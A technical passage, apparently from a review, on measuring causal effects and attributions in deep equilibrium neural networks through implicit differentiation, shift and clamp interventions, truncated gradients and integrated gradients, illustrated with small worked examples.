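Another option is to report all the equilibria. The theory of Bongers and colleagues allows this by associating a separate distribution of outcomes with each solution. The tanh unit has three equilibria, and a researcher might drop the middle one because repeated updates never settle there. The researcher could also weight the other two by how often random starts reach them. With starts spread evenly between −1 and 1, about 21% lead to the lower solution and 79% to the upper. These percentages depend on the choice of starts as much as on the network. In a model with thousands of units, no practical method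 is guaranteed to find every solution.

Bongers and colleagues point out that two unconnected variables can still vary together if each has several solutions and something outside the equations selects among them. In a neural network, the starting state can determine which solution each unit reaches, so two units that always switch together may be linked only by a shared starting state.

The strictest rule is to answer only if the altered equations have exactly one solution. This keeps the theory simple, but requiring proof of uniqueness would exclude most trained networks, including many that reach the same state from every starting point tried. A more practical rule is to give the answer for the deployed solver and starting point, along with the residual and the results from several other starting points, and to make no claim about the equations themselves when those results differ.

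Refusing to report a value is plainly correct when no solution exists. In the network with perfect adaptation, clamping z2 at 2 puts unit 1 at 53.75 after 50 repetitions and at 103.75 after 100, so the step limit alone determines the number a researcher would report.

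## How implicit differentiation measures causal effects

Training a deep equilibrium model requires knowing how its resting state would change if its weights changed slightly. Implicit differentiation computes this from the resting state alone. The same calculation gives the effect of a small change to the input or to any unit's equation, so it can also measure causal effects.

Implicit differentiation measures the effect of one particular intervention, though. If a researcher adds a small amount to unit 1 of the two-unit network, the output changes by 1, 1.8 or 3 times that amount, depending on how they add it. The derivative used in training corresponds to the factor of 3.

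### The derivative of a fixed point

At a fixed point, z* = f(z*, x). Suppose the input changes by a small amount dx. The resting state then has to change by some dz* that keeps the equation true. The layer's output changes partly because x has changed and partly because the state has:

dz* = J dz* + (∂f/∂x) dx

Here ∂f/∂x is the change in the layer's output per unit of change in x when the state stays fixed. Moving the J term to the left and inverting gives:

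dz*/dx = (I − J)^(-1) ∂f/∂x = R ∂f/∂x

This derivation assumes that the fixed point moves smoothly when x changes. The implicit function theorem guarantees this if the layer is continuously differentiable near the fixed point and I − J is invertible, which means that J has no eigenvalue equal to 1. Every input close enough to x then has exactly one fixed point close to z*. The theorem applies even if repeatedly applying the layer does not converge to that fixed point.

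In the two-unit network, I − J has the rows (1, −0.5) and (−0.8, 1) and a determinant of 0.6. Inverting it gives the response matrix, shown here with the effect on y = z1 + z2:

| Change at rest | Adding 1 to unit 1's equation | Adding 1 to unit 2's equation |
|---|---|---|
| z1 | 1.667 | 0.833 |
| z2 | 1.333 | 1.667 |
| y | 3 | 2.5 |

Since x1 enters only unit 1's equation, with a coefficient of 1, the middle column also gives the derivatives with respect to x1.

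### Walks round the loop

When the spectral radius of J is below 1, the inverse equals an infinite sum called the Neumann series:

R = I + J + J² + J³ + …

Entry J_ji is the weight of the arrow from unit i to unit j. A walk is a route along arrows that may visit a unit more than once, and its weight is the product of the weights of its arrows. Entry (j, i) of J² is the total weight of all two-arrow walks from i to j, and the same entry of J³ is the total for three-arrow walks. From unit 1 to unit 2, the one-arrow walk has weight 0.8, the three-arrow walk has weight 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32, the five-arrow walk has weight 0.128, and so on. These weights add up to 1.333, as in the table.

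*Linear Causal Discovery with Interventional Constraints* (2025) interprets the powers of a linear model's weight matrix in the same way. The matrix contains direct effects, and its square contains effects through one intermediary. In an acyclic graph, the series stops after finitely many terms.

In *Causal Discovery for Linear Cyclic Models with Latent Variables*, Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer (2010) obtained the series by repeatedly updating a cyclic model with the same external disturbances each time. A disturbance therefore acts as a shift applied at every update rather than a one-time patch.

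The inverse can exist even when the series does not converge. For the single unit f(z) = 3 − 2z, J is −2, and the series 1 − 2 + 4 − 8 + … diverges. But R is 1/3, which is correct because adding 3 to the equation moves the fixed point from 1 to 2. Damping helps here too. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *On Training Implicit Models*, give the series for a damped iteration as α(I + B + B² + …), where B = αJ + (1 − α)I. With α = 0.5, B is −0.5 and the sum is 1/3. They prove convergence for contractions, but the series converges whenever the spectral radius of B is below 1, as it is here.

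### Solving backwards

The state of a large model can have more than a million entries, so R could have more than a trillion. Training avoids computing it by asking only about one number, such as the loss or the output y. Let g be the list of derivatives ∂y/∂z_i, which measure how the readout responds to each unit directly. The derivative of y with respect to the input is gᵀR ∂f/∂x, where the superscript T stands for the transpose. Multiplying from the left first gives a vector v = Rᵀg, called the adjoint, which satisfies:

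v = Jᵀv + g

This is another fixed-point equation, on the same graph with every arrow reversed. For the two-unit network it becomes:

v1 = 1 + 0.8 v2
v2 = 1 + 0.5 v1

In the first line, unit 1's total effect on y is its direct contribution, which is 1, plus its contribution through unit 2, which is 0.8 times unit 2's total effect. The solution is v1 = 3 and v2 = 2.5, which matches the last row of the table. Automatic differentiation can compute Jᵀv without constructing J. A single solve gives every unit's total effect on y.

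In *Thermodynamic Networks*, Lipka-Bartosik, Blasi and colleagues (2026) propose computing with physical networks whose nodes exchange charge or molecules until the flows balance. The simplest way to find a gradient in such a network is to change each parameter in turn, let the network settle again and measure the loss. With a million parameters, this takes about a million settlings for each training example, while the adjoint method takes one. The researchers interpret each entry of the adjoint vector v as the response of the loss once a small perturbation at the corresponding node has spread through the network. Their method needs the Jacobian, which is easy to obtain in a simulation but may be inaccessible in a physical device.

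### Direct, shift and clamp effects

The intervention that v describes adds a constant b_i to each unit's equation, so that z = f(z, x) + b. The derivative of the resting state with respect to b is R, and the derivative of the output y is v. Entry v_i is therefore the effect on y per unit increase in b_i. A small change dx in the input also shifts each unit's equation, by (∂f_i/∂x) dx.

*backShift* (Rothenhäusler, Heinze and colleagues, 2015) uses shifts to learn linear cyclic causal models from data recorded at equilibrium. The method does not require knowing which variables were shifted or by how much, but it generally requires at least three experimental settings, one of which can be without intervention.

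The direct effect ∂y/∂z_i is smaller in the two-unit network because it excludes all walks between units. A researcher would measure it by changing only unit i while holding every other hidden unit at its current value.

As shown earlier, a shift and a clamp give the same resting state if they bring the unit to the same value, so we can calculate the effect of a clamp from that of a shift. A shift of b moves unit i by R_ii b, so a shift of 1/R_ii moves it by 1. A clamp that moves unit i by 1 therefore changes the output by v_i / R_ii and another unit j by R_ji / R_ii.

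| Small change to unit i | Effect on y | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change it with all other units held fixed | ∂y/∂z_i | 1 | 1 |
| Shift its equation | v_i | 3 | 2.5 |
| Clamp it at a new value | v_i / R_ii | 1.8 | 1.5 |

These figures match the earlier experiments. Clamping unit 1 at 10 instead of 5 raised y by 9 (1.8 × 5), and a shift of 5 raised it by 15 (3 × 5).

The factor R_ii comes from walks that return to unit i. Any walk that starts at unit i can be split at its last visit to that unit. The first part consists of trips that leave unit i and return, and the weights of all possible first parts add up to R_ii. The second part never returns to unit i. A clamp cuts the arrows into unit i, which leaves only walks of the second kind, so dividing by R_ii removes the contribution of the trips that the clamp prevents.

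The two effects are easy to confuse. Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer (2012), in *Causal Discovery of Linear Cyclic Models from Multiple Experimental Data Sets*, define the total effect of one variable on another by an intervention that cuts the arrows into the first variable. By this definition, the effect of unit 1 on unit 2 is 0.8. They later write the matrix of total effects as (I − B)^(-1), where B is their weight matrix, which would make the effect 1.33. The definition and the formula agree only if R_ii is 1, as it is for any variable outside a loop.

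Software can also cause confusion, because the backward pass typically reaches the equilibrium with the values g and leaves it with the values v. Huang and colleagues, for example, solve for v inside a hook, a piece of code that intercepts the gradient at that point. Reading the gradient before the hook gives direct effects, and reading it afterwards gives shift effects. Neither gives the effect of a clamp, although the phrase "the gradient with respect to a unit" may suggest otherwise.

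Clamp effects also take more computation. One backward solve gives every v_i, but each R_ii requires a further solve of (I − J)r = e_i, where e_i has a 1 for unit i and zeros elsewhere. The solution r lists every unit's response to a shift in unit i, and its ith entry is R_ii. For a few units, it may be simpler to run the clamped network, which also shows the effect of a change that isn't small.

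The same argument applies to a direction d of length 1. If the clamp works by adding a multiple of d, as in the earlier formula, its effect on y per unit of change along d is (v·d) / (d·Rd). Adding 1 to both units' equations raises the units by 2.5 and 3. In the earlier example, holding their sum at 20 by this method raised them in the same ratio, by 5 and 6.

### A unit's feedback on itself

R_ii measures how much of a shift applied to unit i remains in that unit once the network has settled. If ℓ_i is the total weight of all trips that start at unit i and end when they first return to it, then R_ii = 1 / (1 − ℓ_i). A value of 1 means there is no net feedback, a value above 1 means feedback amplifies the shift, and a value between 0 and 1 means feedback opposes it.

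Zero and negative values are stranger, and both occurred in the networks used earlier to show how clamps can fail:

| Network | Unit | R_ii | Shift effect on y | Clamp effect on y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z1 = x1 + 0.5 z2, z2 = x2 + 0.8 z1 | 2 | 1.67 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| z = −3z + x, with y = z | The only one | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| z1 = z1 − z2 + x, z2 = 0.8 z1 | 2 | 0 | −1.25 | Undefined |
| z1 = 1.5 z1 − z2 + x, z2 = 0.8 z1 | 2 | −1.67 | −5 | 3 |

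The third network is the one with perfect adaptation, so R_ii is 0 for unit 2. Dividing by R_ii is then undefined, which is correct because clamping unit 2 has no well-defined effect. R_ii equals the determinant of I − J with unit i's row and column removed, divided by the determinant of the whole matrix. If R_ii is 0, the first determinant is 0, so the remaining units do not have a unique resting state when unit i is clamped.

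Small values of R_ii are also a warning sign. When unit 1 keeps 99% of its old value instead of all of it, R_ii for unit 2 is about 0.012 and the clamp effect on unit 1 is −100. This explains the extreme value from the earlier clamp.

In the last network, adding 0.3 to unit 2's equation lowers unit 2's equilibrium value from 8 to 7.5. Unit 2 rises at first, which inhibits unit 1. Unit 1 then amplifies its own fall and pulls unit 2 down by more than the shift raised it. Adding to unit 2's equation and setting unit 2 to a higher value therefore move unit 2 in opposite directions at equilibrium, and their effects on y have opposite signs.

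If the unedited network has a spectral radius below 1, a negative R_ii also means that the clamped network is unstable. The spectral radius condition makes the determinant of I − J positive, so R_ii can be negative only if the corresponding determinant for the remaining units is negative. That requires their part of J to have a real eigenvalue above 1. Repeated updates therefore move the clamped network away from its equilibrium, in this example by a factor of 1.5 each time. A positive R_ii does not guarantee stability, because the remaining units may have two eigenvalues above 1 or oscillate with growing amplitude. Contractions keep every R_ii positive and every clamped network stable.

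### How far the derivative can be trusted

In a linear network, these formulas hold for changes of any size, as long as the altered equations still have a solution. In other networks, they hold only for small changes around one resting state. For example, the tanh unit z = tanh(2z + x) has three resting states at x = 0.5. The derivative dz*/dx is 1.25 at the lower one, −2.1 at the middle one and 0.03 at the upper one. The middle value is mathematically correct, even though repeated updates never settle at that state.

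A claim about a causal effect must specify which equilibrium it refers to. *Equilibrium Causal Games* (2026) makes this explicit for cyclic causal models by applying the implicit function theorem to a selected solution, where the relevant Jacobian must be invertible. The theorem describes how that solution changes under small changes to the model's parameters, but it does not determine which solution a solver would find.

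The derivative grows without limit as x approaches the fold at 0.533:

| x | dz*/dx on the lower branch |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 0.53 | 5.2 |
| 0.5328 | 47 |
| 0.6 | No lower branch |

The response at x = 0.5 is 1.25, so a researcher would predict that raising x to 0.6 moves the unit from −0.80 to about −0.68. The unit actually jumps to 0.99. A large response matrix is a reason to suspect a nearby fold, but an ordinary value such as 1.25 does not rule one out.

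Kinks cause a milder problem. For z = max(0, −3z + x), the resting state is 0 when x is negative and x/4 when x is positive. At x = 0, the slope is 0.25 for a small increase in x and 0 for a small decrease, so there is no single derivative. Few inputs put a unit exactly on a kink, but a finite intervention may push many units across one, and the derivative calculated beforehand does not reflect this.

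### Truncated gradients

Even one backward solve can be expensive. Geng and colleagues note that earlier equilibrium models used more than 30 Broyden iterations for it. Many researchers instead keep only the first b terms of the Neumann series. Keeping one term replaces R with the identity matrix, and is known as Jacobian-free backpropagation. In the two-unit network, truncation gives:

| Terms kept | v1 | v2 |
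|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 2.52 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 2.97 | 2.47 |
| All | 3 | 2.5 |

Huang and colleagues give an exact formula for what is missing. Let D* be the full derivative of the resting state with respect to the parameters, and D_b its approximation with b terms. Then:

D* − D_b = J^b D*

The error therefore shrinks geometrically as b grows, at a long-run rate set by the spectral radius of J. In the two-unit network, J² is 0.4 times the identity, so the first two terms leave out exactly 40% of each effect. If part of the state decays by only 1% per repetition, bringing the error in that part below 1% takes 459 terms.

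A truncated gradient also measures a causal effect, that of a shift that begins at equilibrium and has lasted for b repetitions. Multiplying the v1 column by 5 gives the successive rises in y under the earlier shift of 5. The gradient with one term is the direct effect, and with two terms it happens to equal the clamp effect in this network, because every walk of two arrows returns to its starting point. The two would not be equal in a network with a longer loop or a unit that feeds into itself.

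For training, the direction of the gradient matters more than its length. Geng and colleagues prove that a sufficiently good approximate gradient makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with the exact one, so it still points uphill on the loss. For a truncated Neumann series, their condition holds when the largest stretch caused by J^b is less than 1/κ², where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest stretch caused by ∂f/∂θ, the derivative of the layer with respect to its parameters θ. They report that their approximations, which they call phantom gradients, cut total training time by a factor of roughly 1.4 to 1.7 and performed as well as exact gradients or better.

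A shortcut that trains a model well may still be misleading about which units matter. The one-term result (1, 1) points in almost the same direction as (3, 2.5), with a cosine of 0.996, but it understates the effect of unit 1 by two thirds. Using only one term can also rank units in the wrong order. Suppose unit A keeps 90% of its own value at each repetition, unit B has no feedback, and y = A + 5B. The full shift effects are 10 for A and 5 for B, but one term gives 1 and 5.

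### Differentiating through the loop

Another way to obtain a gradient is to unroll the loop and differentiate through every repetition, as in an ordinary deep network. *From Sequential to Recursive* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) proves that this gives the same gradient as implicit differentiation as the number of repetitions goes to infinity, if the state converges and the spectral radius of J at the fixed point is below 1. Geng and colleagues had already proved a similar result for contractions.

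Wang and colleagues study systems in which predictions guide decisions and the decisions then alter the predictions, such as matching drivers with passengers. In their largest matching problem, unrolling and implicit differentiation had nearly equal errors, 0.170 and 0.171. Each pass through the training data took 2,704 seconds with unrolling and 1,867 seconds with implicit differentiation.

In the unrolled graph, each copy of a unit has its own derivative, which is the effect of patching that copy alone. For unit 1, the derivative is 1 at the last repetition, then 0.8, 0.4, 0.32 and so on at successively earlier ones. These derivatives add up to the implicit gradient, 3.

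After a limited number of passes, the unrolled and equilibrium gradients may differ even if the state has stopped changing. Huang and colleagues give an example in which each pass keeps a share a of the old state and adds 1 − a times an input signal e. Starting from zero, the state after K passes is (1 − a^K)e, while the fixed point is e. If e is 0 for some input, the state starts at its fixed point and the residual is zero. But with a = 0.9, the derivative of the state with respect to e is 0.41 after five passes, compared with 1 at equilibrium. A small residual therefore does not establish that the equilibrium gradient describes a model that stops after five passes.

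This is also a problem early in training, before stable fixed points have formed. Huang and colleagues found that using endpoint gradients from the start made training unstable. They instead differentiated through the last few passes the model had run, which gives a valid gradient for those passes even without a fixed point. At about 400 million parameters and with random training depths, differentiating through at least the last four passes gave a perplexity within 1% of the one obtained by differentiating through the whole loop.

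### Weights as mechanisms

A network's weights are part of its equations, so changing a weight is a soft intervention, which alters how a unit responds to its causes without cutting it off from them. If W_ij is the weight from unit j to unit i in a linear layer, raising it by a small amount δ adds δz_j to unit i's equation. The effect on the output per unit of weight is therefore the derivative v_i z_j. In the two-unit network, this derivative is 3 × 4 = 12 for the weight of 0.5 from unit 2 to unit 1, and 2.5 × 5 = 12.5 for the weight of 0.8 from unit 1 to unit 2.

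For any parameter θ, dy/dθ = v·∂f/∂θ, plus a direct term if θ also appears in the readout. A training step is thus a small soft intervention on many mechanisms at once, and v converts the change in each equation into its effect on y at equilibrium.

Changing a weight is equivalent to a shift only for small changes, since the weight also affects the feedback. If we multiply unit 1's whole equation by a factor, the derivative of y with respect to that factor is 3 × 5 = 15 when the factor is 1. By linear extrapolation, doubling the factor should raise y from 9 to 24, but y rises to 54 because the loop also becomes stronger. This happens even though the network is linear in its states, because its resting state is a nonlinear function of its weights.

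### Designing interventions with equilibrium gradients

Besserve and Schölkopf (2021), in *Learning soft interventions in complex equilibrium systems*, used these gradients to choose interventions. They implemented a cyclic causal model as a deep equilibrium layer and adjusted the intervention by gradient descent until the model's equilibrium was close to a target. This is one of the few works that directly connect cyclic causal models and DEQs.

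Their smooth structural causal model has one differentiable equation per variable, with adjustable parameters in place of the usual random external inputs. They call the model locally uniquely solvable around a known solution if every nearby parameter setting has exactly one solution near the known one. They prove that this holds whenever I − J is invertible at the known solution, the condition given above.

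Besserve and Schölkopf consider interventions that form a Lie group, a smooth family of transformations in which any two combine into another, each has an inverse, and one changes nothing. Examples include multiplying an equation by a positive number and adding a constant to it. A clamp does not qualify because it multiplies the old equation by zero, which no later multiplication can undo. They prove that interventions close enough to the one that changes nothing preserve the model's arrows and its local unique solvability, and that the solution changes smoothly with the intervention. Small shifts and rescalings therefore preserve the solution even in the network with perfect adaptation, where clamping unit 2 eliminates it.

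They applied the method to Wassily Leontief's standard model of an economy, in which each sector's output has to meet demand from consumers and other sectors. The model is output = A × output + final demand, where A specifies how much of each product the other sectors use. Final demand is a constant added to each equation, so (I − A)^(-1) is the economy's response matrix. One more unit of demand for electricity requires more than one extra unit of electricity, because power stations need metal and metal production needs electricity.

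Besserve and Schölkopf modelled each country separately, using data for 200 sectors and ignoring foreign trade. They gave every sector a multiplier and optimised all 200 together to reduce greenhouse gas emissions, with a penalty for changing how many people each sector employed. Varying the penalty produced a trade-off curve for each country. In their model, Germany could cut emissions less than France could before employment fell significantly, and the sectors that lost the most jobs also differed between the two countries. The model is linear and simplified, and the researchers present these results as an illustration of the method.

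Besserve and Schölkopf also looked for interventions that leave a chosen variable unchanged. In the two-unit network, doubling unit 1's equation and halving unit 2's moves the resting state from (5, 4) to (10, 4). Unit 2 stays at 4 because halving its equation cancels the doubling of x1, and the signal round the loop is still multiplied by 0.4. With nonlinear equations, a fixed factor may not be enough, so they trained a small neural network to make the compensating change. This network can use only the information that the adjusted variable already receives from its causes.

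Their theorem gives three conditions under which such a compensating change exists for small interventions. First, the rest of the system must remain locally solvable when the protected variable is clamped, which by the determinant formula means that the protected variable's R_ii is not 0. Second, the adjusting variable must affect the protected one, an effect Besserve and Schölkopf define by a clamp rather than a shift. Third, the causes of the adjusting variable must carry enough information to distinguish nearby parameter settings.

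An artificial economy with three sectors shows why this is useful. Making one sector more energy-efficient lowered the price of its product, which increased demand so much that total energy use rose. When the trained network adjusted a tax to keep the price near its old level, energy use fell. In another artificial example with two loosely connected groups of sectors, keeping the variables that linked them constant confined the effects of each intervention to the group where it was made.

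Besserve and Schölkopf acknowledge that when there are several equilibria, the one they find depends on where the solver starts. They always started from zero, but recommend starting near the observed equilibrium if the solver would otherwise reach a different one. The method also assumes that the equations and their parameters are known, which is a strong assumption for an economy but holds for a trained neural network, because the researcher has access to all its weights.

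## Attributing an equilibrium to inputs and units

Implicit differentiation gives the effect of each small change to a network. Attribution measures how much of a whole output each part accounts for, so a researcher must choose which quantity to divide and which parts to divide it among. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) divides an output among the inputs, relative to a chosen baseline such as a black image. In an equilibrium network, a researcher can also divide the output among the units at equilibrium, or among the copies of each unit in the unrolled graph.

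No published study appears to have tested an attribution method on a deep equilibrium model, although there may be tests on related designs such as implicit graph networks and looped transformers. The evidence therefore consists of small worked examples, an experiment on linear programs, and two studies that used equilibrium gradients for other purposes.

### Gradient times input

With x1 = 3 and x2 = 2, the two-unit network rests at about (6.67, 7.33), and y = 14. The gradients of y with respect to the two inputs are 3 and 2.5. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives shares of 9 and 5, which add to 14. These shares are exact because the network is linear and rests at zero when both inputs are zero. Setting x1 to zero lowers y by 9, and setting x2 to zero lowers it by 5.

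Truncated gradients give smaller shares:

| Terms kept | Share of x1 | Share of x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 6.6 | 3.8 | 10.4 |
| 10 | 8.91 | 4.95 | 13.86 |
| All | 9 | 5 | 14 |

The two-term shares happen to have the right ratio in this network, so a researcher who converted them to percentages would not notice that part of the output is missing. Using one term gives 60% and 40%, close to the exact 64% and 36%, but leaves out almost two thirds of the output.

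In other networks, truncation can get the sign wrong. Adding an input s to the network with the brake gives:

z1 = 1.5 z1 − z2 + x
z2 = 0.8 z1 + s

As shown earlier, the exact effect of s on z2 is −1.67. The gradient is +1 with one or two terms, 0.2 with three, −1.0 with four and −3.18 with seven, before the sum eventually converges to the exact value. If z2 is the output, with x = 3 and s = 0.3, the output is 7.5, of which x contributes 8 and s contributes −0.5. The one-term gradient attributes 0 to x and +0.3 to s, so it misses the contribution of x and has the wrong sign for s.

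### When the solver stops too early

Even the full implicit gradient can be wrong if the solver has not reached a fixed point. The best evidence comes from work on adversarial attacks, which use the gradient to change each pixel of an image slightly in the direction that should increase a classifier's error. Accuracy should fall if the gradient is right.

Yang, Pang and Liu (2022), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, attacked DEQs that classify CIFAR-10 images. They trained one model with only 8 forward and 7 backward solver iterations. Its state was far from equilibrium, since the residual was always more than 75% of the size of the layer's output.

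| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 78.24% |
| Ten steps along the implicit gradient | 79.97% |
| Ten steps along an unrolled gradient | 37.07% |
| Repeated queries, without gradients | 5.95% |

An attack that followed the implicit gradient made the classifier slightly more accurate. The gradient formula assumes that z* = f(z*, x), which was far from true in this model. An attribution based on the same gradient would have been just as misleading, with no sign of an error in the calculation. When Yang and colleagues trained a model with 50 forward and 50 backward iterations, attacks using their two estimates of the gradient at the final state were similarly effective, reducing accuracy to 37.77% and 36.70%. These experiments test the gradient's direction but not its size, so they don't show that attribution shares computed from it would be accurate.

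Later designs address the problem. *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* describes gradients through ordinary DEQs as approximate and proposes a version with exact gradients. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (Sato, 2026) presents a design whose forward and backward passes are both guaranteed to converge, and reports a speed-up of up to 4.75 times on CIFAR-10 with a small loss of accuracy. With any design, a researcher can check a gradient by changing an input slightly, solving for the equilibrium again, and comparing the change in the output with the change predicted from the gradient.

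### Integrated gradients

A correct gradient can still give a poor attribution when the network is nonlinear. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). Raising x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the function is flat beyond x = 1. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore zero, so gradient times input attributes none of the increase to x.

Their solution, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. If F is the network's output, the share of input i is:

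IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫ ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα, with α running from 0 to 1

In the example above, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the average is 0.5 and the share is 2 × 0.5 = 1. In general, the shares add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In the two-unit network, the gradient is the same everywhere, so integrated gradients with a baseline of zero again gives 9 and 5.

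Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points along the line usually approximate the integral to within 5%. In a DEQ, each point requires a forward and a backward solve. Starting each solve from the previous point's solution saves time and helps the solver stay on one branch when there are several equilibria.

### A jump that the integral misses

Completeness requires the output to be continuous. The output is continuous if the layer is a contraction and varies smoothly with its input, because the fixed point then cannot jump. Convergence of the solver does not guarantee continuity. The unit z = tanh(2z + x) settles from every starting state, but its lower equilibrium disappears as x rises past 0.533, so an output at that equilibrium jumps.

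Suppose the unit starts at its lower equilibrium at x = 0, and x rises gradually to 0.6. The unit moves from −0.958 to 0.989, a change of 1.95, in three stages:

| Part of the path | Change in z | Included in the integral |
|---|---|---|
| Lower branch, up to x = 0.533 | 0.250 | Yes |
| Jump to the upper branch | 1.694 | No |
| Upper branch, up to x = 0.6 | 0.002 | Yes |

Integrated gradients therefore accounts for about 0.25 of a change of 1.95. Gradient times input accounts for even less, 0.014, because the upper branch is almost flat at x = 0.6.

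Sundararajan and colleagues recommend comparing the sum of the shares with the actual change in output and using more points if the two differ. Here the comparison reveals the problem, but adding points never removes it. A coarse approximation might also look right by accident, because with points 0.03 apart, a single point at x = 0.5328, where the gradient is 47, adds 1.4 to the sum.

Restarting the solver from z = 0 at every point hides the fold but creates another gap. At x = 0, the solver stays at z = 0, which is an unstable equilibrium. For any positive x, however small, iterating the layer leads to the upper branch. The output now changes by 0.989 between x = 0 and x = 0.6, but the integral accounts for only 0.031 of that change because it misses the jump at the baseline.

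Hysteresis creates a further difficulty because the change in output itself depends on the route. Lowering x from 0.6 back to 0 leaves the unit on the upper branch, at 0.958, so the output changes by only −0.031. *Generalized Integrated Gradients* (Merrill, Ward and colleagues, 2019) includes the axiom that swapping the baseline and the input should reverse the sign of every share. No complete attribution can satisfy this axiom here if it follows the unit in both directions, because it would have to assign the single input 1.95 one way and −0.031 the other.

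Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that methods which integrate the gradient along a path are the only ones that satisfy completeness and three other axioms. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that the supporting theorem does not apply to neural networks. The theorem comes from cost-sharing theory, where raising a participant's demand never lowers the total cost and shares are never negative. The three restored a version of the claim by adding an axiom.

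The counterexample uses a path along which an input moves back and forth. Such a path still gives complete shares for a smooth function, but it can change the branch on which the tanh unit ends up, so a researcher first has to decide which resting state to explain. If two runs start from different states, the starting state needs its own share, and when x is the same in both runs, that share must be the whole difference between their resting states.

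### Who gets credit for a jump

Merrill and colleagues developed their method for credit-scoring models that contain decision trees, whose outputs jump when an input crosses a threshold. They integrate the gradient over the continuous stretches and add the jumps separately. *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020) summarises the rule that an input receives the whole jump if the threshold involves only that input. This rule gives x the full 1.95 for the tanh unit.

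With more than one input, the answer is less clear. Take z = tanh(2z + x1 + x2), with both inputs starting at 0 and ending at x1 = 0.4 and x2 = 0.2. The fold is at x1 + x2 = 0.533, so neither input reaches it alone.

One approach replaces the jump with a steep ramp that depends only on x1 + x2, then applies integrated gradients while making the ramp steeper and steeper. Since x1 changes twice as much as x2, it receives twice the credit, 1.30 against 0.65. Another approach uses Shapley values, a method from game theory that introduces the inputs one at a time and averages each input's effect over all orders. Whichever input comes second causes the jump, so the shares are nearly equal, at 1.00 for x1 and 0.94 for x2.

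Both divisions are complete, and Merrill and colleagues' theory does not determine which is right. Their uniqueness proof covers boundaries at right angles to the input axes, as in decision trees, and they note that smoothing other boundaries in different ways gives different shares. In a DEQ, the boundary at a fold will usually be slanted or curved. Reporting the size of such a jump and the inputs at which it happens would be more informative than reporting a precise split.

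### Different layers with the same solutions

Sundararajan and colleagues also propose an axiom called implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input should receive the same attributions. Exact equilibrium gradients satisfy it as long as both networks follow the same solution. They depend neither on the solver's path, as *DDEQs* (2025) points out, nor on the form of the layer. Truncated gradients do depend on the form, as four versions of the two-unit network show:

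| Layer | Exact shares of x1 and x2 | One-term shares |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 and 5 | 3 and 2 |
| Original, damped with α = 0.5 | 9 and 5 | 1.5 and 1 |
| Equations swapped between units | 9 and 5 | −6 and −2.5 |
| Equations solved in advance | 9 and 5 | 9 and 5 |

The exact shares agree even though, as shown earlier, these layers can respond differently to clamps. Input attribution therefore does not show which unit affects which.

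Relevance propagation divides the output among the units of the last layer, then divides each unit's share among the units that feed it, and so on back to the inputs. *Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization* (2021) notes that implicit models have no prescribed computation graph, so a researcher has to supply one, usually by unrolling the layer. If the two-unit network runs long enough, dividing each unit's share in proportion to its incoming signals gives 9 and 5 again.

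The agreement can fail in nonlinear networks. Sundararajan and colleagues give a pair of equivalent feedforward networks that receive different attributions from two propagation methods, layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT. Adding a loop to their example gives two equilibrium units:

Version A: z = max(0, 0.5z + x1 − x2 − 1)
Version B: z = max(0, 0.5z + max(0, x1 − 1) − x2)

For nonnegative inputs, both versions settle at 2 max(0, x1 − x2 − 1). With x1 = 3 and x2 = 1, the output is 2, and integrated gradients with a zero baseline assigns 3 to x1 and −1 to x2 in both versions.

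DeepLIFT replaces the derivative of each nonlinear step with the ratio of the change in its output to the change in its input, both measured from the baseline run. In version A, the step's input goes from −1 to 2 and its output from 0 to 2, so the ratio is 2/3. Propagating this ratio around the loop gives shares of 3 and −1. In version B, the outer step's ratio is 1, but the inner step turns a change of 3 in x1 into a change of 2, so the shares are 4 and −2. Both pairs sum to 2, so checking completeness would not reveal the discrepancy.

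When there are several solutions, even gradient methods lose their invariance. Steinmann, Zečević and colleagues (2022) ran the closest direct test in *Machines Explaining Linear Programs*. A linear program finds the quantities that maximise a linear objective within linear limits, and a neural network can use one as an implicit layer. They applied gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion (removing part of the problem and solving again) to small problems such as packing a knapsack or routing a flow through a network.

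The attributions were usually reasonable when the problem had one solution, with some exceptions. In one flow problem, an edge carried seven ninths of the total flow, but every gradient-based method assigned zero attribution to its capacity. When several solutions were equally good, the attributions depended on which one the solver returned. Steinmann and colleagues conclude that completeness and implementation invariance do not carry over to linear programs.

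Completeness can fail in a simple case. Suppose a factory can make ten items in total and makes only whichever of two products has the higher price. When one price passes the other, production switches from ten of one product to ten of the other. The gradient of production with respect to price is zero on both sides of the switch, so integrated gradients attributes none of the change to the prices.

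Steinmann and colleagues judged most attributions by inspection. They also acknowledge that one could exclude the solver from the model, which would weaken their argument about implementation invariance. Still, attributions in equilibrium networks also depend on the solver. The tanh unit's gradient at x = 0.5 is far larger on the lower branch than on the upper one, so two solvers that reach different branches could lead to very different attributions for x.

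### Dividing the output among units

When x1 = 3 and x2 = 0, the two-unit network rests at (5, 4) and y = 9. A common way to measure a unit's importance is to ablate it by clamping it to zero. With unit 1 at zero, unit 2 receives no input and falls to zero, so y falls by 9. With unit 2 at zero, unit 1 rests at 3, so y falls by 6. The two effects add up to 15, which is more than the total output of 9.

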